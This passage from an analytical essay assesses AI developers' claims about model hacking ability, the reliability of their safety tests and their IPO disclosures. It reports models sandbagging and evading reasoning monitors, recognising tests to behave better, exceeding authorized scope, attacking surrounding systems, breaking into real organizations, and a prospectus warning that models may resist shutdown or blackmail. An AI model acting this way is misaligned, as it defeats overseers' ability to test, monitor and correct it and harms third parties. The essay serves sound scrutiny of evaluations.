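| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | not completed |

The newer results come from Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. On the company network, GPT-5.5 equaled the early version of Mythos Preview, which gives some support to people who called the two models equal. But ten attempts are too few to show that the newer checkpoint was better, because two equally good models would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time.

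More demanding tests showed a clearer gap between Mythos Preview and other models. ExploitBench, built by two researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security firm Bugcrowd, tests whether a model can build attacks from 41 known flaws, all since fixed, in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Mythos Preview reached the highest level of control on 21 of the 41. No other model reached that level with the same harness, and only one did with a different harness, on two flaws. On ExploitGym, a set of 898 known flaws with some standard defenses switched off, Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times and Opus 4.6 succeeded 15 times.

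Cheng and his co-authors work for Anthropic, and the company ran its own models on both benchmarks. But a program scored the ExploitBench attacks, and the benchmark's creators checked Anthropic's results and transcripts. A somewhat generous set-up is also unlikely to explain the difference between 0 and 21.

In June, Epoch combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. It estimated that Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Epoch explained that many of the tests first used to compare the two models couldn't separate them because both scored close to the maximum.

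Epoch's estimate isn't fully independent of Anthropic. Much of the jump comes from four sets of tests, and Anthropic itself ran Mythos Preview on three of them (ExploitBench, ExploitGym and a test of attacks on cryptocurrency contracts). AISI ran the fourth, and its own analysis also suggests a jump. In February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* found that both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above that trend, though AISI couldn't tell whether a faster trend had begun.

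### How good was it at finding flaws?

Epoch counted the serious flaws publicly recorded by 21 large organizations and found that they exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and by 262% in May. This is the most dramatic evidence on finding flaws, but also the hardest to interpret, because either a better model or more spending on searches could explain the rise. Anthropic had just offered its partners up to $100 million in credits for searching their code, and OpenAI was paying for searches too. If companies had spent 3.6 times as much on searching with an older model, and each dollar had found as many flaws as before, the count would also have risen by about 260%. The warning that the model was dangerous may have prompted some of the extra searching.

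To separate the effect of a better model from the effect of more spending, someone would have to give an old model and a new one the same budget to search the same code. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has published the closest comparison. Anthropic's second *Project Glasswing* post (22 May 2026) reports that Mozilla found 271 flaws with Mythos Preview in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Opus 4.6 had the first chance to find the easy flaws, which put Mythos Preview at a disadvantage. But the post doesn't give the cost of either search, so part of the difference could still come from greater effort.

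The test most often cited against Anthropic comes from curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. In *curl up 2026 summary* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026), its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, describes receiving a report from someone who had scanned the code with Mythos Preview. The report listed five "confirmed" security flaws. Stenberg's team accepted one, of low severity, and judged three to be false positives and one an ordinary bug. Epoch counts all four rejected findings as false positives. Older AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, including fixes for probably a dozen or more security flaws. Stenberg concluded that the hype around Mythos had been "primarily marketing".

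Defenders of Mythos Preview replied that curl had few flaws left to find. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a security tester, stresses how thoroughly people had already checked the code, and Epoch thinks earlier AI tools had already found what Mythos would have found. But later that month, Stenberg reported that curl had a record twelve confirmed security flaws awaiting publication. Most were probably in the code when Mythos Preview scanned it, so that single scan seems to have missed flaws that other researchers, many using AI, found within weeks. Those researchers made many more attempts, so this doesn't show that their tools were better, but it does weaken the argument that few flaws were left.

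Stenberg's result deserves extra weight because he had no competing product, though he admits to taking criticism of curl personally, and a short list of flaws reflects well on his work. He also cautioned that curl is only one program and that Mythos might do better on others.

Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes a test by AISLE, a company that sells its own AI system for finding flaws. AISLE gave eight small, cheap models the specific pieces of code in which Mythos Preview had found two of its best-known flaws. All eight found the flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, but only one fully worked out the old flaw in OpenBSD. Many people, including Newport, cited this as proof that cheap models could do what Mythos did.

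Fort claimed less than that. His models didn't have to search a large program for the right place to look, and some of the prompts contained hints about the kind of mistake to consider. The models also didn't build working attacks, which Fort thought Mythos Preview was especially good at.

A reader then suggested giving the models the FreeBSD code after its developers had fixed it. Six models each reviewed the broken and fixed versions three times. They reported a flaw in all 18 reviews of the broken code, but also in 12 of the 18 reviews of the fixed code. A warning was therefore only 1.5 times as likely when the flaw was present, which makes it barely worth a programmer's time to check. One model got every answer right, while three others reported the flaw every time in both versions.

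Other attempts to repeat Mythos Preview's finds have had conflicting results. The security company Semgrep pointed several models, including Opus 4.6, at the right files and asked them to find vulnerabilities. According to the security tester's essay, none found either flaw. But The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that when another company, Vidoc, tried the OpenBSD flaw, Opus 4.6 found it all three times. Different harnesses may explain the conflict.

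### Were the flaws real?

Anthropic answered part of Khlaaf's question about false positives six weeks after the announcement. By 22 May, Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects (programs whose code anyone can read) and reported 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly at six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were high or critical. If the rest were similar, the true number of serious flaws was about 3,900. "Thousands" was therefore probably accurate, although the model's count was about 60% too high. Anthropic didn't explain how it chose which flaws to have checked first, so a smaller share of the unchecked ones could turn out to be real or serious.

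Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert, still wasn't satisfied. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, flatly denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and he objected that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details. He also found it strange that developers had fixed so few of the flaws: 75 of the 530 serious ones that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic's explanation was that most of the reports were recent and that volunteers were overwhelmed. Stenberg's description of his working days supports the second part. (Schneier has a possible interest of his own, since the security tester found that he appears to be an adviser to AISLE.)

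In a later review for the security vendor VulnCheck, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) checked Anthropic's public list of reported flaws. Of the 2,736 entries, developers had fixed 202 and Anthropic had withdrawn 245. Garrity saw the large number of withdrawals as a reason to doubt Anthropic's claim that over 90% of its findings were real.

The list doesn't settle this, because most of the reports were still open. If no more turned out to be wrong, Anthropic would have withdrawn only 9% of all the reports, about what its claim would predict. If the open reports turned out to be wrong as often as the closed ones, it would withdraw more than half. The second outcome is less likely, since a developer can probably reject a bad report faster than fix a real flaw.

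Garrity's evidence on severity is stronger. When Claude and a program's developers rated the same flaws, Claude called 91.5% of them high or critical and the developers only 51.3%. He also found that Anthropic's figures were inconsistent. For example, one page gave 421 fixed flaws, while the list had only 202.

### Claim by claim

| Claim | Main evidence | How far to believe it |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview was a large advance in building attacks | 21 of 41 on ExploitBench, against none for other models with the same harness; AISI's simulations; Epoch's index | Very likely true |
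| It was a large advance in finding flaws | For: Mozilla's tenfold rise. Against: curl. Unclear: the rise in recorded flaws | Probably better, by an unknown amount |
| It had found thousands of serious flaws | Outside reviewers confirmed 62.4% of a large batch as serious | Probably true, but Claude overrated the severity of many |
| Releasing it widely could have caused severe harm | No test against defended systems | Plausible, still unproven |

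Epoch reached a similar view on the first two claims. It thought Mythos Preview's main advantages in finding flaws were probably fewer false positives and better judgment about which flaws mattered. Garrity's severity figures count against the advantage in judgment, though he compared Claude with human developers, while Epoch compared Mythos with earlier models.

Newport was right that the announcement alone deserved little weight. But he suggested that Mythos Preview might be Opus 4.6 adjusted to do better on a few benchmarks, and later tests of how well it builds attacks make that very unlikely. He went from giving a claim no weight to treating it as probably false, and a company's profit motive doesn't justify that step.

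### What this means for other warnings

Most of the sceptics didn't claim that AI hacking is harmless. Stenberg wrote that all modern AI models are good at finding flaws and that anyone with time could now use them for this. If AISLE is right that cheap models can do much of the same work, Mythos Preview was less special than Anthropic suggested. The public would also be in more danger, because keeping one model off the market would achieve little. A warning like Anthropic's combines the claim that a technology is dangerous with the claim that the company's own version is far ahead. The second claim is the one that helps to sell shares, so it needs more outside evidence.

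Danger claims are also unusually hard to check, because a company's reason for withholding a model is also a reason not to let outsiders test it. Anthropic partly addressed this by publishing cryptographic hashes of documents about many flaws that developers hadn't yet fixed. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and it reveals nothing about the document's contents. When Anthropic later publishes a document, anyone can recompute its hash and confirm that the company had written the same text in April. This rules out inventing the discovery afterward, but it doesn't show how serious the flaw was or how much a person helped to find it.

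In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models as good as Mythos to be widely available within 6 to 12 months. By September, OpenAI had reported a perfect score on ExploitBench for GPT-6 Astra, though the model had safeguards meant to stop customers from using that skill for attacks. Anthropic was right that its lead wouldn't last, and its critics have less reason to call the warning a sales pitch for something only Anthropic could make.

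People sometimes have to act on a warning before anyone can check it. A bank that could spend $1 million on urgent security work to prevent a $100 million loss should do so if there is even a 2% chance that the warning is right about that loss. The bank can still doubt the developer's account of its model. In April, AISI advised installing updates promptly, controlling access and keeping good logs, which would have been worthwhile even if Mythos Preview had turned out to be ordinary.

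Some critics suspect that large developers use these warnings to frighten the public so that governments will pass rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow, or that keep freely available models off the market. Altman hinted at something similar when he said that some people in the industry use safety concerns to justify keeping AI in the hands of a small group.

Anthropic's April announcement only modestly supports this theory. In it, the company didn't ask for licenses or for limits on competitors' models. It offered to help officials assess the risks and suggested that an independent body might eventually take over the security work. But it also called the new hacking abilities a reason for the United States and its allies to keep a "decisive lead" in AI, which would benefit an American AI company.

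Even if Anthropic did hope to influence regulation, the ExploitBench results would be just as good. The motive matters more when a company goes from describing what its model can do to recommending what governments should do. Tests showing that AI can build attacks support spending more on fixing software, whichever company has the best model. They don't show that the United States needs a lead over other countries, or that a rule written to suit the largest developers would make anyone safer. A lawmaker could accept Anthropic's evidence about hacking and still ask people with no stake in the company to design the rules.

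## Can a developer's own safety results be relied on?

A developer that calls its model safe enough to release has usually made every decision behind that conclusion. It picks the harms to test for, decides how much ability would be too much, and writes or selects the tests. Its staff then try to bring out the model's best performance and judge whether the results exceed that limit. The developer also wants to launch the model, and a bad result can delay it.

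### Making a safety result

The thresholds leave a lot of room for judgment. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level for hacking if it can either find unknown flaws and build working exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI wrote both conditions and also decides how many systems count as "many".

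Safety results can most easily give false reassurance when testers fail to elicit a model's full abilities. Meta once concluded from its own tests that a model lacked dangerous hacking skills. Other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, and the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. The model still wasn't dangerous, so Meta's conclusion was correct, but its tests hadn't justified that conclusion.

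Anthropic measured a score of 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. METR had already measured 0.51 for the older Sonnet 3.6 on the same part. Anthropic cautioned that the scores weren't directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to doubt that 0.24 was the most Sonnet 3.7 could do. Scores also depend on how many attempts are counted. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

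Even when a test is well run, someone has to interpret the results. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Its o3 model matched or beat human experts on most of the biology tests OpenAI reported. OpenAI still placed o3 below its danger threshold, without explaining what score would have led it to decide otherwise. It may have been right, because answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it, but a reader couldn't have concluded from the scores that o3 was below the threshold.

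### What a clean result is worth

A developer's failure to find a dangerous ability in its model is strong evidence that the ability is absent only if the test would probably have found it. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has the ability. A strong test detects the ability in 90% of models that have it and correctly finds nothing in 95% of models that lack it. A clean result is then 9.5 times as likely from a model without the ability as from one with it, and it lowers the observer's estimate from 30% to about 4%.

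If a weak test catches the ability only 30% of the time, the ratio falls to about 1.4, and a clean result lowers the observer's belief only to 24%. Clean results from five such tests would lower it to about 9% if the tests miss the ability for unrelated reasons. If all five miss it because nobody gave the model the right tools, the last four results add no evidence.

A developer can estimate how often a test misses something by planting what the test is supposed to find. OpenAI did this by telling GPT-6 Astra to evade the systems that monitor its written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without the monitors detecting it, and could sometimes evade them while carrying out sabotage tasks. A clean report from those monitors is therefore weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, though the results don't show that Astra hides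 its abilities when nobody asks it to.

### When the model recognizes the test

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave better during the test. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes a passage from Anthropic's system card that shows why this is hard to track. Anthropic's measure of how often the model mentions being tested had improved since the previous version, but further analysis suggested that Opus 4.6 could often distinguish tests from real use without mentioning it. Anthropic later found significant awareness of testing in Mythos 5, which also didn't always mention it.

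A model's ability to recognize tests matters most when the tests measure behavior. A hacking test still shows how well a model can hack if the model recognizes the test and does its best. But if a model stays within its instructions only when it suspects a test, its results show very little about what it will do for a customer. Suppose a test catches a badly behaved model 90% of the time when the model doesn't recognize it, but such a model recognizes the test 60% of the time and then behaves well. The overall catch rate falls to 36%, and an observer who saw a 30% chance that the model was badly behaved should lower that estimate only to 22% after a clean result.

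Outside testers also build artificial tests, so a model may recognize theirs as well as the company's. If it recognizes both, two clean results may be little better evidence than one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that awareness of testing may be more common than the company believes.

More realistic tests should help. In a simulation OpenAI ran on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to write incriminating things in its reasoning. If the flags depended partly on that reasoning, some of the drop could be due to the monitors missing more of Astra's misbehavior. For example, if they caught 80% of Sol's misbehavior and 60% of Astra's, half as many flags would mean that Astra misbehaved two-thirds as often as Sol.

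### Studies of what companies publish

Since 2024, twelve developers have published safety frameworks, which set out how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%.

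The totals are low partly because the standard is demanding, since aviation has had decades to develop its practices. AI companies' existing commitments are a better comparison. A company that adopted the best of these on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, which is the most damaging finding for judging safety results. Many of the thresholds rely on words such as "severe", so a reader can't tell in advance which test results would cross them. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. A company with a vague threshold and no auditor has a lot of freedom to decide after the test that the model passed.

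The scores cover only written commitments, so a company would score well for detailed promises even if it broke them, and a careful company that published little would score badly. Stelling and her co-authors did this work at SaferAI, which had helped write the framework of G42, which ranked third. Rankings also depend on the criteria. Stelling's team gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, which also assesses companies' other safety work, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

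*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined what developers report about less catastrophic harms, such as bias, privacy violations and environmental damage. It graded 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders, on a scale from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough detail to understand the evaluation properly). Developers' reports averaged 0.77, and outside evaluations 2.64.

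That gap probably exaggerates how much more careful outsiders are. Reuel and colleagues found outside studies by searching for evaluations of each harm, so a study that ignored the harm was unlikely to turn up. But they gave a developer's report a zero for every harm it left out. They also graded how much detail a report gave, not whether its method was sound.

The changes over time are more informative, because they compare developers' reports with one another. The average score for reporting on environmental costs fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released three years later. The earlier figure covers only four models, but scores also fell within individual companies, which suggests that developers knew how to report these costs and largely stopped doing so.

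The researchers also interviewed ten people from organizations that develop models. One, from a for-profit company, said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." Another said that companies had stopped reporting on the environment to avoid looking bad. Ten interviews are too few to tell how common these motives are, but what developers reported fits them. Developers reported most consistently on offensive content, which embarrasses their customers, and only 8% of their reports covered the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content.

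### Thresholds that move

A company can also avoid a bad result by changing the threshold. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI included specific danger thresholds in its draft framework and removed them from the final version in August 2025. Its Grok 4 model exceeded the draft's hacking thresholds.

Anthropic has revised CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8*, the old threshold covered models that could significantly help people who want to build such weapons, while the new one covers only models that can substitute for scarce, world-leading experts. He thinks the new threshold is harder to reach, and objects that Anthropic called the change a clarification in its system card, when it had correctly called it a revision in the policy itself.

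The threshold's wording could decide the result. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but still placed the model below CB-2. Developers can have good reasons to revise a threshold, for instance if a shortage of experts is what stops attackers. But Anthropic revised this one as its models approached it, and a reader who sees only "below CB-2" in two successive system cards wouldn't know that the meaning had changed.

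In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor. Stelling and colleagues scored the previous version of the policy, but they had already warned that companies that measure risk relative to their competitors could weaken their standards together.

Anthropic's safety results are somewhat more believable now that it has dropped its pledge to stop after a bad one. A company that has made such a promise has a strong reason not to find a bad result, and Anthropic now has less to lose by reporting that a model is dangerous. But its reports also do less to protect the public, because the company is no longer committed to stopping after a bad result.

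### Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says in its second paragraph that two outside evaluators, METR and Frontier Design, tested the model before release. The next sentence says that Opus 5.5 did better than any earlier model on Anthropic's main alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as intended across thousands of simulated scenarios. A reader could easily assume that METR had confirmed this result.

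METR (2026) says its evaluation of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 examined only how the model might speed up AI research. It did not assess alignment or check whether Anthropic had complied with its own thresholds. The table lists the main findings in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model beside METR's work.

| Anthropic's finding | What METR's work adds |
|---|---|
| The model is far from replacing Anthropic's researchers, and AI has not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development | Some support from a short, preliminary test |
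| It can help make known chemical or biological weapons but is below the threshold for novel ones | Nothing; METR did not test this |
| The risk of catastrophe from misalignment is "low" | Nothing; METR did not assess alignment |
| With production safeguards off, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested | Nothing, though Anthropic had little reason to invent it |

METR's test was fairly small, with five tasks and ten business days of access to the model. Anthropic didn't pay for the work, but it could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

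Better tests might have been hard to find. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi says he complained in his review of an earlier model that Anthropic's autonomy tests no longer distinguished between models and that the company was now "going on vibes". METR's staff have the same difficulty. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

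The finding about the pace of development was also close to Anthropic's threshold of 2. METR's later work inside Anthropic suggested that progress had roughly doubled and that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. Without AI, the pace would have been 1.2 times the earlier rate, so AI had multiplied it by about 1.7 (2 divided by 1.2). If progress had tripled, which wouldn't have surprised METR, and AI's share of the acceleration was the same, the pace without AI would have been 1.4 times the earlier rate, and AI would have multiplied it by about 2.1 (3 divided by 1.4), just over the threshold. "No sustained doubling" is probably true, but it doesn't mean that AI's effect is small.

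The unfavorable findings are the easiest to believe. Besides the low refusal rate, Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 handled long conversations about surveillance and influence operations worse than its predecessor did. The refusal result is less alarming because customers normally use the model with extra safeguards. The same test also found that Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security work more often than any other model, so the low refusal rate may partly reflect that it refuses less of everything.

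### OpenAI's decisions on Astra

OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) dates that conclusion to the previous night. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, after its experts had watched Astra break out of a hardened browser and take full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

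The rating led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards, and to limit the model's most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. OpenAI also warned that safety checks could interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. Even if the rating attracted some customers, OpenAI could have avoided all of these drawbacks by testing less thoroughly.

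In the 1 September announcement, OpenAI also judged that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk enough for release, and the model came out two days later. This judgment deserves more scepticism than the first because it allowed the launch to go ahead. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to get around the hacking rules, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other safeguards that look for repeated abuse. Still, the refusal rate alone doesn't show that the safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI didn't publish a figure for all of them together.

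OpenAI also reported that Astra never attacked the surrounding systems when it faced the hardest hacking tasks, while Sol tried to in 56% of tests. In this account, unlike the one in November, OpenAI made clear that both models ran without active cyber safeguards. (The November figure for Sol was 48%. In the changelog to Astra's system card, OpenAI (2026) notes that it had updated some of its alignment tests by 22 September, which may explain the difference.)

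A result of zero is stronger evidence the more tests were run, and OpenAI's post doesn't give the number. If there were 100, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Sol's bad result shows that the test can detect misbehavior, which makes Astra's good result more informative, provided Astra didn't recognize that it was being tested.

In late September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. Giving up a launch while raising money is good evidence that OpenAI took the result seriously. It also suggests that OpenAI's internal tests can stop a release, which makes a later model's passing them more meaningful. The sacrifice was limited, though, because OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 by mid-November.

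### Admitting to incidents

When a company admits that its models broke into someone else's systems, hardly anyone doubts that it happened. The admission is also evidence about whether the company would report the next incident, but only if it could have kept this one secret.

Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be candid or secretive. Suppose also that a candid company has a 60% chance of disclosing an incident that nobody else knows about, and a secretive one has a 10% chance. A disclosure then raises the observer's belief that the company is candid from 50% to 86%. If outsiders already know about the incident, even a secretive company will probably have to admit it. If the chances of disclosure are then 95% for a candid company and 85% for a secretive one, a disclosure raises the observer's belief only to 53%.

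OpenAI's admission about the Hugging Face attack is closer to the second case. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out. By then Hugging Face had good reason to look for the culprit. OpenAI deserves some credit for what it published afterward, including a technical report. It also said that the safeguards on its commercial products would have prevented the attack, based on retrospective testing. OpenAI benefits if people believe that claim, and outsiders can't repeat the test.

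Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured tests. This looks more voluntary, but it came two weeks after Hugging Face's announcement, when every developer had a reason to search its records and to worry about what others might find. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from its own models, which did nothing to help it sell models or shares. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published six days before the disclosure, recalled that the company had assessed the alignment risk of Claude Fable 5 as "very low". The August risk report's overall assessment was "low".

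The earliest breach by Anthropic's models happened in April. Either the company knew for months and said nothing, or nobody there noticed its models breaking into other organizations' systems. The second explanation would mean Anthropic didn't conceal the breaches, but it would also make its safety results less reliable, because a company that missed those breaches could have missed others.

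## Does a stock market listing make a company's claims more reliable?

A company that is about to sell shares has more reason than usual to impress people, but investors can also recover money from it if it misleads them. The motive to impress continues after the sale. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), most of Anthropic's existing shareholders have to hold some of their stock for up to 180 days, until about the middle of May 2027, and the co-founders for up to 365 days. Many of the people who write Anthropic's launch posts and system cards would therefore like the share price to be high when these restrictions end.

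### What investors can sue over

The strictest liability comes from Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. It lets people who bought the newly registered shares sue if the registration statement, which contains the prospectus, misstated a material fact or left out a fact that readers needed to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Directors and the banks that sell the shares are liable too, unless they can show that they investigated with reasonable care. They therefore have a financial reason to question a claim before it goes into the prospectus.

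Section 11 is a limited deterrent because investors can't claim for any loss above the offering price. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and they opened at $111.50 and fell within a week to $73.85. Someone who bought at the open and sold at the low lost $37.65 a share but could claim at most $9.15. While the price stays above $83, nobody can claim a loss under Section 11, even if the prospectus contains a falsehood.

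A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Courts usually dismiss suits over vague praise, which lawyers call puffery, because no reasonable investor would rely on it. In a prospectus, OpenAI's heading "A new standard for professional work" would probably count as puffery, while its score of 62.5% on a spreadsheet test would be a statement of fact.

Many safety claims are opinions, which investors can sometimes sue over. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement just because it turns out to be wrong, but it can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about how it formed the opinion. If a company wrote that it believed its model was safe but didn't mention that its own testers disagreed, investors might have a case.

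In 1995, Congress shielded many forecasts by listed companies from investors' lawsuits, provided the company adds meaningful warnings, but it excluded forecasts made in connection with a first public offering. Courts can still dismiss a suit over an excluded forecast under a separate doctrine if specific warnings accompanied the forecast. A company going public therefore has a legal reason to add warnings to its forecasts, whether or not it is worried about them.

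The Securities Act also limits what a company can say before the sale. On 1 June, Anthropic (2026) published a notice under Rule 135, which allows only a few basic facts about a planned offering. When Anthropic (2026) filed publicly on 26 October, its notice gave the exchange and ticker symbol and referred readers to the banks for a prospectus. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) lets companies keep publishing ordinary factual information for customers, so product launches can continue.

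These limits discourage hype, but they can also keep a company from answering questions. For *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), a Los Angeles Times columnist asked Anthropic about its finances and the founders' control, and the company declined to comment, citing the quiet-period rules.

A listed company has to publish regular financial reports, which its chief executive and finance chief certify, and disclose certain major events within days. Insiders also have to report their trades. Anthropic's finance chief reported in *SEC Form 4* (Rao, 2026) that he used options to buy 830,000 shares at about $1.30 each on 27 November and sold them the same day for about $75 million. He kept two million shares and options on millions more, so the sale is poor evidence that he doubts the company's prospects.

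A launch post isn't part of the registration statement, so Section 11 doesn't cover it. Rule 10b-5, a general antifraud rule, can cover a false claim in the post if the claim is material and the company made it knowingly or recklessly. That rule also applies to private share sales, so OpenAI already risks a fraud suit over what it tells its investors.

### What the auditors check

Auditors fully examine a company's annual accounts and usually give interim figures a lighter review. Their opinion doesn't cover benchmark scores, the share of code that Claude writes or the results of safety tests.

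It doesn't normally cover measures of customer growth either. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) lists two from the prospectus. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900 in twelve months, and "net revenue retention" was about 900%, which roughly means that existing customers were spending nine times as much as a year earlier. Companies have some freedom in how they define such measures, though they are liable for the ones they include in a prospectus.

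Accurate accounts can also support different headlines. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, including a non-cash loss of $72.4 billion from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments. Its operating loss was $693 million. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the company profitable because it had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion. These figures are consistent, and readers have to know which one is relevant to their question.

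### The prospectus beside Anthropic's other statements

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, can speak more freely in essays and interviews than the company can in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October. His statements and the filing differ most on growth. In Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025), Amodei called Anthropic the "fastest growing software company in history at the scale that it's at." In the prospectus, Anthropic warned that its growth rate "may not be sustainable" and "may decrease."

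Anthropic's revenue growth had already slowed before it filed its S-1. Revenue rose by about 145% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, but by 47% from the second to the third, which ended almost four weeks before the filing. Some critics accused Anthropic of hiding its third-quarter results. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company couldn't have prepared full results to the required standard in 26 days and expected them in the next amendment. That amendment came a week later and included the results, which showed that an operating profit of $974 million had turned into a loss of $567 million. Investors could therefore see the loss before they had to decide whether to buy.

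A company can mislead people by describing something that has already happened as a possibility. In 2024, Unisys, a technology company, paid a $4 million penalty after the SEC found that it had described hacking risks as hypothetical when it knew of two intrusions. Anthropic seems to have been more careful about its own incidents. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents as examples of what autonomous AI can do.

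Anthropic made bold claims about capability. The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril*, which carries Reuters' analysis of a September draft, quotes the draft's description of a coming "Powerful AI" that "can exceed top human experts across nearly all cognitive domains" and would run for weeks with little or no human help. Amodei had been more precise elsewhere. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* recalls his warning in September that in six to 12 months, AI might be able to seize control of the whole internet by directing a swarm of agents. Readers can check his forecast by September 2027, but they can't show that the draft's forecast has failed, because it gives no date.

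Anthropic's prospectus is blunter about misaligned behavior than its marketing. The launch post for Claude Opus 5.5 presented the model as Anthropic's best yet on its main alignment test. In the prospectus, investors read that models could "resist shutdown" and even resort to "blackmail" to stay in operation, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* adds that Anthropic couldn't guarantee it would correctly identify which capabilities to restrict.

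In the September draft, Anthropic also conceded that models' awareness of tests was "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety." Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* quotes this passage and notes that the draft gave no figure for safety spending. But Anthropic said elsewhere that month that safety work used about 6% of its AI research computing in a sample week in July.

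Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that in September 2025 Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" with AI at 25%. The passages that news outlets quote from Anthropic's prospectus say only that AI "could" pose catastrophic or existential risks. An investor can't tell from that word whether Anthropic means a chance of one in four or one in a million.

### Did Anthropic play down the danger?

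Mowshowitz thinks it did, "quite a lot." He objects that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats most alignment problems as ordinary engineering, and understates how much Anthropic would give up for safety. He thinks the company wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible.

One of the most widely quoted warnings fits his complaint. It concerns systems that are "misused, replicated, weaponized, or allowed to operate with a high degree of autonomy," with no mention of who would misuse them or allow them that autonomy. Another warning applies to AI that companies don't develop and deploy "responsibly," and Anthropic says it does both responsibly. But Anthropic also wrote that there was "no assurance" its own efforts to reduce the risks would succeed, so it didn't attribute all the danger to others.

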